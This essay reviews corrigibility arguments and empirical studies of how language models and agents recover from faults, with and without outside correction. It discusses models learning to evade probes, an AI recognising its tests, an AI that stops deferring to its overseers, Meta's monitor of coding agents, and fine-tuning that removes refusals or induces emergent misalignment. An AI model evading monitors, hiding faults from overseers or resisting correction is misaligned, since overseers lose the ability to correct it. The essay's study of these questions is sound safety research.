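Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system that starts close enough to being corrigible will become more so. An ordinary agent that builds a successor will pass on its own preferences, including any errors in them. A corrigible agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences instead. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it can predict that the overseer would want the approximation improved. Each generation should therefore correct some of the errors it inherited.

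If this is right, developers don't have to give the first system exactly the right values. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. He also thinks getting close enough may be fairly easy, since a system doesn't need an accurate model of people to predict that they want the off button to work.

Christiano calls this a simplification, since some small changes could still push a system out of the basin. He also grants that if a system has to learn corrigibility, what it learns may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that corrigibility of this kind doesn't protect against such failures.

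Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, proposes training AI systems to have corrigibility as their only goal. Under this proposal, nearly corrigible systems will help people make them more corrigible, and so will gradually become fully corrigible "by being modified by their creators". But Harms adds that corrigibility may be "anti-natural", so that nearly corrigible systems learn to be less corrigible over time, and does not know which effect would be stronger.

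*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes a weaker arrangement in which the AI answers truthfully when people ask about its faults but does not look for them itself. The three arrangements divide the work roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Who notices the fault | Who diagnoses it | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's corrigible agent | The agent and its overseer | The agent and its overseer | The agent, when it builds a successor |
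| Harms's nearly corrigible system | Mainly its creators | Its creators, with its help | Its creators |
| Gillen's truthful system | Its creators, partly by asking it | Its creators | Its creators |

In Harms's version, the basin belongs to the joint system of the AI and its creators. The creators do most of the correcting, as the stranger did for Morris, and the AI contributes mainly by helping rather than resisting.

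*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) offers a way to secure that contribution by converting almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist updates. At each step, the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in simple simulated worlds and, when applied through the prompt, in language models. Someone still has to find the faults, even if the system accepts every fix.

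### A ship tested on a lake

Gillen thinks the joint system will soon stop finding them. He imagines someone building a cargo ship unlike any before it. The builder can test the ship as often as necessary, but only on a lake. The customer needs it to survive a storm in the middle of the ocean after ten years of wear.

The first tests on the lake are useful. The ship leaks or handles badly under certain loads, and the builder fixes each problem until the ship passes every test. But the lake has no ocean waves and can't reproduce ten years at sea. The builder has to estimate the greatest stress a wave could cause, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. The builder also has to make similar estimates for salt, sea life and crew mistakes. Fixing only the problems that appear on the lake will not produce a robust ship, and trying changes blindly until each problem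 goes away has no chance of producing one.

An AI system faces easy conditions while it has little control over its situation and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. Conditions become harder once it has helped run, say, ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Gillen gives human examples of what might emerge only then. People may have a desire they never think about while it is out of reach. They may have habits that please their teachers, but drop them after examining them closely. Or they may be guided by an imagined supervisor, but only on subjects where they think the supervisor knows more than they do.

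The cycle of testing and fixing depends on faults that people can see and understand, and Gillen describes it as running out of fuel once they have dealt with those. The fixes may also be worse than they look. The easiest way to stop bad behaviour is to train the model against examples of it, but developers then can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the tests. Models trained against fixed probes, for example, learned to evade them.

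Suppose a model has 100 faults, and tests can reveal 80 of them. If each round of fixes halves the number of faults the tests still reveal, fewer than one of those is left after seven rounds. The test results then look almost perfect, but the 20 faults the tests could never reveal remain. If a quarter of the fixes only taught the model to pass the tests, about 40 faults remain, and the developers can't see any of them.

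A corrigible AI would want to help, but Gillen thinks it could do little about faults that appear only in new conditions, because it would be guessing about them, as its developers are. He doesn't expect much from introducing the new conditions slowly and testing throughout, since an AI more capable than its testers may recognise the tests. Reading the AI's written reasoning in advance would also miss many of these faults. He expects developers to see ambiguous signs of trouble, retrain the system until the signs disappear, and then give it more freedom.

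Harms, who had argued with Gillen in person, now lists the basin metaphor among the serious flaws in the 2024 proposal. One reader of the proposal argues that the metaphor exaggerates the advantage of corrigibility, but that the advantage is still real and important.

### Can the cycle keep going?

Gillen also considers the case for steady improvement. Its supporters accept that some faults will escape every test, but argue that each fault caught improves the odds. They expect better tools for examining a model's internals to catch some faults that its behaviour doesn't reveal, and a better understanding of training to lead to better fixes.

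Gillen agrees that correcting visible faults helps, but argues that the gains level off quickly as those faults run out. Developers therefore have to estimate the risk that will remain and decide whether to accept it or stop until they can build corrigibility that would survive new conditions. He makes his own estimate by listing ways a design could pass every available test and still go wrong later. After doing this for several theories of how intelligence works, he concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail".

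That conclusion is hard to check. Gillen calls his estimates very rough. He admits that searching for flaws can make implausible ones seem likely, though he thinks people also tend to overlook designs they did not intend. The ship example illustrates how tests can miss what matters, but we can't use it to estimate how much today's tests of AI systems miss.

One reader asks why there couldn't be a middle period, when the AI is starting to meet the new conditions and can warn its developers. Gillen accepts that some changes might be gradual, such as the AI's growing sense that it knows more than its overseer, but he expects most to be sudden, because people usually realise suddenly that they don't endorse a habit. According to a further comment, dropping the habit can take much longer, and people often lose their religion in stages. In this comparison, the developers are like a pastor who hears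 each doubt and talks the believer out of it. Gillen agrees that this sometimes works, but says doubts can also build up unacknowledged until there is a crisis.

Another reply is that an engineer can test whether the ship's bolts will hold after ten years. The engineer can damage the paint, leave sample joints in warm seawater for about a month, until they have rusted as much as they would in ten years, and then test their strength. This works because engineers can measure how much warmth speeds up rusting. A similar test for AI would require knowing how years of learning and self-modification change a system's goals, and Gillen complains that nobody understands this well enough.

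The most optimistic reply is that the AI could take over the correcting. Suppose it aims to serve people's interests and knows it is unsure what those interests are. It would treat each correction as evidence, and as it became more capable it would find more of its own mistakes. Gillen objects that such an AI stops being correctable after enough updates, whereas corrigibility is supposed to last even if the designers made mistakes in setting its goals. The reader answers that strong new evidence can always change a good reasoner's mind, and that by the time the AI stops deferring to people, it will understand human values at least as well as they do.

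If the reader is right, people would eventually stop being part of the system that repairs the AI, and the AI would meet the stricter requirement of recovering by itself. But if the AI were wrong about people's values, they might no longer be able to correct it.

### Correcting the corrector

Including the overseer in the system also brings in the overseer's faults. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Dai, 2022) points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose preferences may be a distorted version of the overseer's true values. For example, the overseer may prefer advisers who agree with them, or have no interest in arguments against a favourite moral belief. An AI that served these preferences perfectly could make the results worse.

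Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if human values also have a broad basin of attraction, so that the joint system moves towards better values from a poor start. But if they do, a developer who tried to give an AI human values directly could also succeed despite small errors, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

One reader suggests that corrigibility at least makes wrong preferences less likely to become permanent. Dai is not convinced, because an overseer who avoids criticism could make them permanent anyway. Another reader thinks the basin is probably wide in some directions and narrow in others, and would have the AI look for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake.

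The same problem could arise at the bank. If the managers care only about sales, they may see nothing wrong with reckless advice, and may tell the developer to "correct" an assistant that has become too cautious for them. The bank would then reliably return to its own standard, but its customers would still lose their homes. A financial regulator added to the system could object, but that would help only if the regulator's own standard was sound.

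## Who did the correcting: evidence from steered models and erring agents

Whether a supervisor counts as part of a system depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary, but how much difference the supervisor made is a question of fact. Suppose a bank's loan agent enters a customer's income in the wrong field, a supervisor sends it a note, and it corrects the entry two steps later. The note may have caused the correction, but the agent might have noticed the mistake anyway when the totals came out wrong, or any interruption might have made it look at the form again.

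To choose between these explanations, a tester needs two controls, one with no note and one with a sham note. A developer can create both by copying the agent partway through the task.

### Pushing a model off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied recoveries that happened without outside help. They asked five open models to explain how to do 38 things, on subjects from mathematics to housekeeping, and disrupted each answer by steering the model towards an unrelated topic.

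The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features that often match recognisable concepts, such as cookery terms. The researchers adjusted the strength of each direction so that a model's first attempt at an answer would average about 30 out of 100. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts, and counted a new one only when the steered model explicitly started again.

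In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt's flaw was a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in under 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the questions alone don't explain the restarts.

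The steering stayed on throughout, so these recoveries can't have happened because the pressure stopped, which was a possible explanation when the students' conversations with Minerva became safe again.

The 3.8% covers only recoveries that the model announced, so some of the gap between the models could be a difference in how often they announce a correction. The researchers also tried a judge that looked for silent recoveries, but it was unreliable. Where it gave 8 or more out of 10 for recovery, a person gave 3.3 on average. The researchers chose which layer of the largest model to steer partly because the behaviour was clearer there, so another layer might have given a lower rate.

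### What triggers a restart, and what sustains it

A model might restart its answer because something in it detects the interference with its activations. Or it might just react to the off-topic words it has already written, as it would if someone else had written them.

McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and gave them to Llama-3.3-70B without steering, as if it had written them itself. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same questions, and only about half of those restarts helped.

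The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. It is less certain that steering makes restarts rarer, because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early. Across all questions, the steered model's restart rate was 7.4%.

This result weakens the idea that the model detects tampering, but the model still restarted without outside help, just as a writer who rereads a page and finds a mistake has found it unaided.

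After a restart, the model has to stay on topic while the steering continues. Language models tend to continue text in the same manner, so a few corrected sentences might be enough to keep the answer on topic. The researchers tested this with 447 recoveries, scoring the relevance of three kinds of text, all written under steering.

| Text scored | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| An answer started from nothing | 8.7 |
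| A continuation of on-topic text from the unsteered model, as long as the corrected passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own restart raised it by about 46, so on-topic text alone explains roughly half of the improvement. The researchers suggest several explanations for the rest. The words of a correction may keep a model on topic better than other relevant text, restarting may activate other internal mechanisms, or the model may use the steering as a clue to what it should suppress.

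Selection could also explain some of the difference. The study's definition of recovery requires the later attempt to score higher than the first, whereas the continuations in the second row were not selected for success.

### Making restarts rarer or more common

If the model itself produces the restarts, disabling the parts responsible should make them rarer. McKenzie and colleagues looked for features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26. Setting these to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling 26 random features that were about as active raised recoveries slightly, to 4.2%, which could be chance. On 20 new questions from other subjects, disabling the chosen features cut recoveries by 30% to 45%.

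So part of the cause is inside the model, though most restarts still happened with these features disabled. About half of the features were more active when the answer was on topic, and disabling only those reduced recoveries about as much as disabling only the others. The researchers don't claim to have found an off-topic detector.

A developer can also make restarts more common from outside. When the researchers added a line telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, the model restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. It tried to recover more often, but its success rate stayed at about half of restarts.

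The model still found the right answer itself, but 11 of those 14.8 percentage points depended on a sentence somebody else wrote. Like the bank's standing instruction, that sentence supports the behaviour only while it is present.

Training produced a similar gap between attempted and successful corrections. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that began off topic, admitted the mistake and then answered properly. They trained it only on the correction, so that it would not learn to go off topic. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. A tester who counted phrases such as "wait, that's not right" would have thought the model had become much better at recovering. The researchers tried only one training method, and training with the steering switched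 on might have worked better.

Models that reason at length before they answer can also notice a mistake without recovering from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, showed such models passages of reasoning about a different question. The models usually recognised that the passages were irrelevant, but when the researchers inserted the same passages into the models' own reasoning, the models often continued from them. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped with some kinds of bad reasoning, but the models still scored well below their usual level. Short irrelevant passages disrupted the larger models more than the smaller ones, so the largest model's advantage under steering may not apply to other disturbances. The models tested are also much weaker than current ones.

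### Agents that resolve their own errors

Agents make mistakes without anyone steering them. *When to Intervene?*, the October 2026 study of errors in AI agents, examined 1,259 records of agents using websites and desktop software. The records contained 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725 (52%) without additional help. They resolved 66 of 201 errors (33%) in one set of records, which covered only web tasks, and 659 of 1,202 (55%) in the other. Different models produced the two sets, so the gap doesn't show that errors in web tasks are harder to recover from.

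In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site to try again.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent gave no sign of recognising the error. For example, an agent might keep switching between two product pages although it already knows that only one product fits the budget, then choose that one and move on. Like Dijkstra's ring, it recovers by continuing its normal work. Perhaps nobody noticed the fault in such cases.

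The researchers had two models label the errors, and three people checked every label. The 52% still depends on how they counted recoveries. An agent recovered if it resolved that particular error, even if it later failed the task. If the same error came back, it counted as a new one, so an agent that made and fixed the same mistake three times would add three recoveries. But some errors that remained when a record ended might have disappeared in a longer run.

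### Does an error message count as help?

These agents had no extra help, but they still received their usual inputs, including screenshots, page contents and replies from their tools. If the airline's site had displayed "Please enter a departure city" and an agent had then filled in the field, the agent might not count as having recovered by itself.

A system can hardly correct its behaviour without information about its effects. A thermostat has to read the room's temperature, and each machine in Dijkstra's ring has to read its neighbour's number. The airline's message would also appear for any customer, whether or not anyone was watching this agent. But the site's designers foresaw the mistake, so they did the detection and much of the diagnosis in advance. An agent that recovers only on well-designed sites owes some of its success to the designers.

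How much an error message contributes depends on its content. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the harness, the program that runs a model and connects it to its tools. They reran tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had failed, this time with a harness that returned error messages and allowed up to three retries.

On questions about a short passage, the new harness fixed 76.9% of the failures that had produced an error signal and 1.3% of those that had not. Nearly all of these fixes were to the format of the answer. The model received a message that its answer was empty or invalid, with a request for one short phrase from the passage, which is close to telling it what to do.

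On a programming test, by contrast, the model was shown an error in at least 70% of its runs but repaired at most 2% of those it responded to. The error indicated that the program had failed, but not where or why. On spreadsheet tasks, failures with an error signal were only slightly more likely to be rescued than failures without one (21.5% against 17.4%).

It seems reasonable to treat a message as part of the agent's surroundings if it would appear anyway and only reports what happened. A message that names the remedy is more like a standing instruction, even if a website supplies it. A tester can avoid arguing about borderline cases by listing the messages the agent received and rerunning the agent with them blanked out. If the agent will only work on sites that display these messages, its dependence on them may do no harm, but the developer should still know about it.

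### Ninety per cent of what?

Agents that did receive help had a much higher recovery rate. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that Meta uses to watch its coding agents. When the program detects that an agent is stuck in a loop, ignoring its instructions or misusing a tool, it inserts written guidance into the agent's conversation. Another model then reads the next 15 steps and judges whether the misbehaviour has stopped and the agent is making progress. It judged that the agent had recovered in 4,723 of the 5,194 conversations with a single intervention (90.93%).

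All of those agents had received guidance. Meta also ran a control group without it, but the researchers give no recovery rate for that group. The guidance added about six percentage points if 85% of the agents would have recovered anyway, and about 41 if only half would have. The program works in the background, so its guidance sometimes arrives late. The researchers noticed that some agents had already recovered by then.

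The figure also leaves out many of the harder cases. If an agent went wrong again and the program stepped in a second time, the conversation was counted in another group, where the recovery rate was 79.07%. The combined rate for both groups is 84.9%.

The comparisons with controls show smaller effects. In one experiment, the program checked some conversations without intervening and found misbehaviour in 18.61% of checks. Where it also gave guidance, it found misbehaviour in 15.14%, a drop of about a fifth. In the main trial, 5.29% of tool calls failed without guidance and 5.07% failed with it. Engineers also had to step in 4.2% less often with guidance.

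Guidance could have had a large effect on the agents that needed help despite these small differences, because the trial's averages include many conversations in which nothing went wrong. Guidance also can't prevent the first misbehaviour in a conversation, because the program has to detect it before it can respond. But the small differences don't show that the effect was large. The difference between 18.61% and 15.14% is less certain than the published significance test suggests, because the test compared about 8,000 checks from only 1,470 conversations, and checks from the same conversation are likely to resemble each other.

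The missing number could come from the conversations that the program checked without intervening. The same judge would only have to read the 15 steps after each detection and count how many agents recovered on their own.

### Two runs from the same moment

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for single tasks. Their agent did household chores in a text-based game. Partway through, the harness showed it an out-of-date description of its surroundings. Four moves later, the researchers copied the run. One copy carried on, while in the other the harness made the agent look around again. The model always chose the most likely next word, so the two copies could not diverge by chance.

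Across the 65 tasks compared in this way, the agent completed 50 with the extra look, but it also completed 40 of those without it. The look therefore rescued ten tasks, and it spoiled one that the agent completed without it. Counting every success after the intervention as a rescue would give five times the true number.

In a sham version, the harness looked around but hid the result from the agent, and eight of the ten rescues still happened. In most of these cases the agent didn't need the new information, and the interruption itself may have been enough. Small changes can also alter the course of a long task by chance. A larger comparison tested an immediate extra look, which rescued 17 of 106 tasks and spoiled ten. When the agent's information had been correct all along, the look rescued two and spoiled six.

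*RIPPLE* used the same idea to test critiques of a coding agent's work. The runs in each comparison started with the same model, prior work, files, remaining budget and random seed, and differed only in the critique the agent saw next. Researchers call this a matched-prefix design because the runs are identical until that critique.

| Critique | Recovered | Broke something that had worked |
|---|---|---|
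| Full critique | 62.9% | 2.4% |
| None | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Generic, with the same length and style | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Fluent, but pointing in the wrong direction | 25.6% | 18.9% |

The agent mostly needed a direction, and an interruption alone was not enough. The full critique had a 23.1-point advantage over no critique. A critique that gave only the direction kept 15.6 points of that advantage, while one that gave only the evidence kept 4.9. Delaying the full critique by five turns lowered the result by 16.9 points, which is a reason to doubt how much late guidance from a program like Meta's can achieve.

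Agents did worse with the wrong critique than with no critique, so the wrong critique is a poor substitute for advice that merely fails to help. Comparing the full critique only with the wrong one would suggest that good advice adds 37.3 points rather than 23.1. The wrong critique is still useful for testing whether an agent can recognise bad advice. These agents often followed it, whereas Morris would not have believed a stranger who said the Sears Tower was in France.

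*RIPPLE* aimed to train an agent to write such critiques itself, and the agent's critiques came within 3.6 points of those from the model that taught it. A critique the agent writes itself is part of its own work rather than outside help, so the recovery rate without it understates what the agent can do alone.

### More than another try

An agent that fails a task may succeed on a second attempt by chance. If an intervention includes another attempt, a tester may wrongly credit the intervention for that success unless they also repeat the task with nothing changed. Jin and colleagues ran this unchanged repeat for three kinds of failure by Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often the next attempt succeeded.

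| Cause of failure | Plain rerun | Written advice on the task | Error messages and retries | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed action or invalid answer (428 cases) | 4.34% | 18.41% | 33.50% | 48.18% |
| Broken procedure (53 cases) | 9.43% | 20.75% | 9.43% | 37.74% |
| Missing knowledge (267 cases) | 0.37% | 1.50% | 0.37% | 65.54% |

Error messages and retries did far better than a plain rerun when an action had failed. They did exactly as well as a rerun when the agent had broken a procedure, so there is no sign that the messages helped there.

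The new harness added messages and retries together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The harness gave the agent at most four attempts. If each had succeeded only as often as a plain rerun, which rescued 4.34% of the failed actions, four attempts would have rescued roughly 17.4% at most. The harness rescued 33.50%, so something more than repetition probably helped. However, the researchers ran the model with as little randomness as possible, and more varied attempts might have succeeded more often.

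Switching to the stronger model corrected the most failures of every kind, but Jin and colleagues point out that this replaces the agent rather than repairing it. Reloading the old copy of the bank's assistant is also a replacement.

*RIPPLE* also checked whether extra computation could explain its results. On one coding benchmark, training raised the share of problems the agent solved from 50.8% to 57.3%. The trained agent also wrote more text, so the researchers let the original agent write about as much, split between two attempts, and it solved 53.2%. More than a third of the gain could therefore be had without training the agent in recovery.

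A correction made entirely from outside may not last, because the agent can undo it. In one part of *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, the harness corrected the mistake and let the agent continue. In 20 of 180 runs, the agent undid the correction at least once. Agents that had corrected the error themselves, with the help of a plan, later undid their own correction in 18 of 168 runs, almost the same proportion. A tester who stopped watching as soon as the error disappeared would have counted all of these runs as recoveries.

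### When an agent has "recovered by itself"

A tester can say that an agent recovered by itself on a particular occasion only if a complete record shows that no help arrived after the error. *When to Intervene?* supports that claim for its 725 recoveries, provided that ordinary messages from websites and tools don't count as help.

The stronger claim that an agent can recover by itself requires a tester to start the agent from the faulty state many times without helping it. Studies in which some agents receive help can therefore provide good evidence about self-recovery, as long as they also report what happened to the agents that received none. McKenzie and colleagues add the strictest condition, since their models had to recover while the cause of the trouble was still acting. Llama-3.3-70B did so in only about one answer in 26.

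If an agent did receive help, the right description depends on the comparison.

| What the tester found | What the tester can say |
|---|---|
| The agent recovered after help, with no comparison | It recovered after help, for unknown reasons |
| Copies without help recovered just as often | It can recover by itself, and the help added nothing measurable |
| Sham help worked as well as real help, and both beat none | It can recover when something interrupts it |
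| Real help beat sham help | It recovers more often with guidance |

These descriptions apply to rates, not to individual recoveries. In *RIPPLE*, 62.9% of runs recovered with the full critique and 39.8% without one, so at least 37% of the recoveries with the critique depended on it, but the two rates don't show which ones. Xiao and colleagues could identify the ten tasks that succeeded only because of the extra look, because they ran each task with and without it and removed randomness from the runs.

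## Whether the good behaviour was lost or only blocked

A correction may give a system something it lacks or let it use something it still has. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the bank's reckless assistant on 50 sound letters about mortgages, and the assistant then gives sound advice on pensions and medicines too. The letters don't cover either subject, so the model must already have had the knowledge behind its new answers, and the letters only changed whether it used that knowledge.

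The same reasoning applies to any correction that contains much less information than the behaviour it restores. If the correction is very small, or carries no information about the desired behaviour, the system was probably still capable of that behaviour and the correction only unblocked it.

The strength of this evidence depends on a ratio:

chance that the correction works if the capacity is blocked / chance that it works if the capacity is missing

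If the chance of success is 90% when the capacity was only blocked and 10% when it was lost, a success is good evidence that it was only blocked. If the chances are 90% and 80%, a success is very weak evidence. Sound advice on pensions takes a lot of knowledge that 50 letters about mortgages could not teach. Refusing harmful requests may take very little knowledge, because the same apologetic sentence works for nearly all of them.

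### Ten examples and an apology

Models that refuse harmful requests can stop doing so after further training on harmless material. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how easily refusal comes back. They gave two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Neither copy then complied with any of the 330 harmful requests in a standard set.

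The researchers next trained all the weights of both copies on 100 harmless instructions. The first copy then complied with 85.70% of the harmful requests and the second with 59.60%. Other abilities suffered less. For example, a copy trained to answer science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after the same training. Harmless training does not always do so much damage. The released model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests when the researchers trained all its weights, but with 2.4% when they trained only an adapter.

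Ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. The researchers also tried correcting the model without changing its weights, by making every reply begin with a fixed apology such as "I'm sorry". This cut compliance from 85.70% to 34.85% in the first copy and from 59.60% to 2.12% in the second.

The apology contains no information about which requests are harmful, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the model could still recognise harmful ones. In their view, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, on a vast body of text. Safety training then links those representations to refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data breaks this link near the model's output but leaves the recognition intact.

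They looked for the surviving signal with a logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into scores for the next word, as if that layer were the last. For each layer they calculated:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the sound model, the margin became positive near the output. In the damaged model, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance words rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. This fits the view that the refusal signal was still present but a stronger compliance signal outweighed it. The evidence would be better with the same measurement on a model without safety training, since harmful requests might raise the scores of refusal words there too.

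The researchers also copied activations from the sound model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the sound model's margin, but a model computes its next word from those activations, so copying them nearly amounts to copying the answer. The smaller effect of copying from earlier layers is more informative, and suggests that much of the damage is late in the network.

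### The same apology in untrained models

An apology might make any model refuse, even one without safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) had already tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* on the same set of harmful requests, using base models, which have been pretrained but not safety-trained.

| Model | Harmful replies normally | Harmful replies after an apology |
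|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 256 safety examples, then damaged | 85.70% | 34.85% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 safety examples, then damaged | 59.60% | 2.12% |
| Llama 2 7B, no safety training | 68.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 7B, no safety training | 85.4% | 14.1% |

The apology removed about four-fifths of the harmful replies from the two base models, compared with three-fifths for the first damaged model. A longer opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", cut the base models' rates of harmful replies to 2.1% and 1.0%. Qi and colleagues point out that text beginning with a refusal seldom goes on to fulfil the request, and that a model learns this pattern in pretraining.

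The result for the first damaged model is therefore no evidence that its safety training survived. The second did better than either base model, which could mean that more of its safety training survived because it had received more to begin with. But the two studies used different models, judges and apologies, so the comparison is rough.

The apology also helps produce the refusal, because it sets the reply up as one. To find out whether the model still recognises harm, a tester should put the same apology before replies to harmless requests. If the model refuses those too, it is only continuing the apology, and its refusals don't show that it recognises harm.

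Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes how a model chooses the first few words of its reply. When Llama 2's chat version received harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A behaviour that depends so much on its opening words could be quick to teach, break and restore. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the same model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. If a small change is evidence of a capacity that was already there, the safe model had kept its capacity to do harm. Pretraining probably supplies the capacity for both good and harmful behaviour, and later training affects which one the model uses.

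### Repairs that use the original model

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) restored refusal without using any safety examples. They developed their method to recover abilities such as mathematics and evaluated it mainly on those abilities.

The method starts by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. It splits each resulting matrix of changes into components and ranks them by size. Abro and Tahir assume that a few large components carry the new skill, while the many small ones are noise that built up during training. For a square matrix, they keep only components more than about 2.858 times the size of the median one:

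repaired weights = original weights + large components of the change

They tested two small models, each fine-tuned separately on three sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each version refused.

| Model and training material | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0 | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, encyclopedia questions | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
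| Qwen, medical exam questions | 95.0 | 99.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama, encyclopedia questions | 87.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama, medical exam questions | 87.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |

In the four cases where fine-tuning had reduced refusal, the repair recovered between 59% and 100% of the loss. It also reversed increases in refusal. After training on encyclopedia questions, Qwen refused 15.6% of harmless requests, up from 2.8%, and the repair brought this down to 4.0%.

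Discarding components of the fine-tuning change moves the model back toward its original weights, which contain everything the original model had learned about refusal, so the correction carries information about refusal even though it appears not to. Discarding every component would reload the original model. A fine-tuned model is always the original plus a change, so subtracting enough of the change will restore a behaviour whether fine-tuning had blocked it or destroyed it.

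The repaired models kept 97.3% of their performance on the new tasks, so learning those tasks did not require losing refusal. It is less clear that the choice of components mattered much, because averaging the original and fine-tuned weights repaired 76.3% of the damage to other abilities, compared with 80.9% for the new method. Abro and Tahir's main safety results do not include averaging.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, offer more direct evidence that safety survives fine-tuning. They measured loss, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability, before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the losses of the original and fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.994 on harmful examples but only 0.014 on ordinary instructions. Across six models, the correlation on harmful examples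 was at least 0.77. The researchers infer that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms largely intact.

Their correction changes the adapter so as to raise the loss on harmful examples without raising it much on ordinary ones. The basic step is:

change = **H**⁻¹**g**

Here **g** is the direction in which the loss on harmful examples rises fastest, and **H** describes how sharply the loss on ordinary examples curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of **H** keeps the change small in directions where it would disrupt ordinary work. The correction cut the rate of harmful responses from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen and from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama 3.1 8B.

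After the correction, Qwen's losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with the original model's. But the correlation had already been 0.994 when the model was responding harmfully to about a quarter of the requests, so it is a very weak indicator of whether a model refuses. Shifting all the losses equally does not change their correlation. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by 3, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would assign a higher probability to all those texts.

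This correction also supplies information, because it uses 306 harmful prompts and each step shrinks the adapter slightly, which moves the model back towards the original. It did not fully restore the original's resistance. When the researchers made replies begin with a few compliant words, the corrected Llama model gave harmful completions 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the correction and 47.4% for the original.

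### Reversing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test, because the corrective training can be on a subject far from the behaviour it restores. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code then reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of training steps on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%.

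Training on good health advice could hardly teach a model from scratch not to recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that bad examples make it more likely to act as a malicious one. They found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o's activations that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering against it reduced the misalignment. If they are right, the model can still act as a good character, and a few good examples bring that character back.

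The model corrected with secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one corrected with health advice. Wang and colleagues think that examples from another subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while examples from the same subject do more to reverse the original training. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The researchers also warn that other forms of misalignment may not be so easy to correct.

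They had no comparison with training on neutral material, which Epifano (2026) supplied in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then continued training copies of the misaligned model on 1,712 examples of different kinds. The last column gives the quality of the models' medical answers out of 100. The original model scored 85.5.

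| Further training | Misaligned answers | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | About 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | About 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | About 73 |
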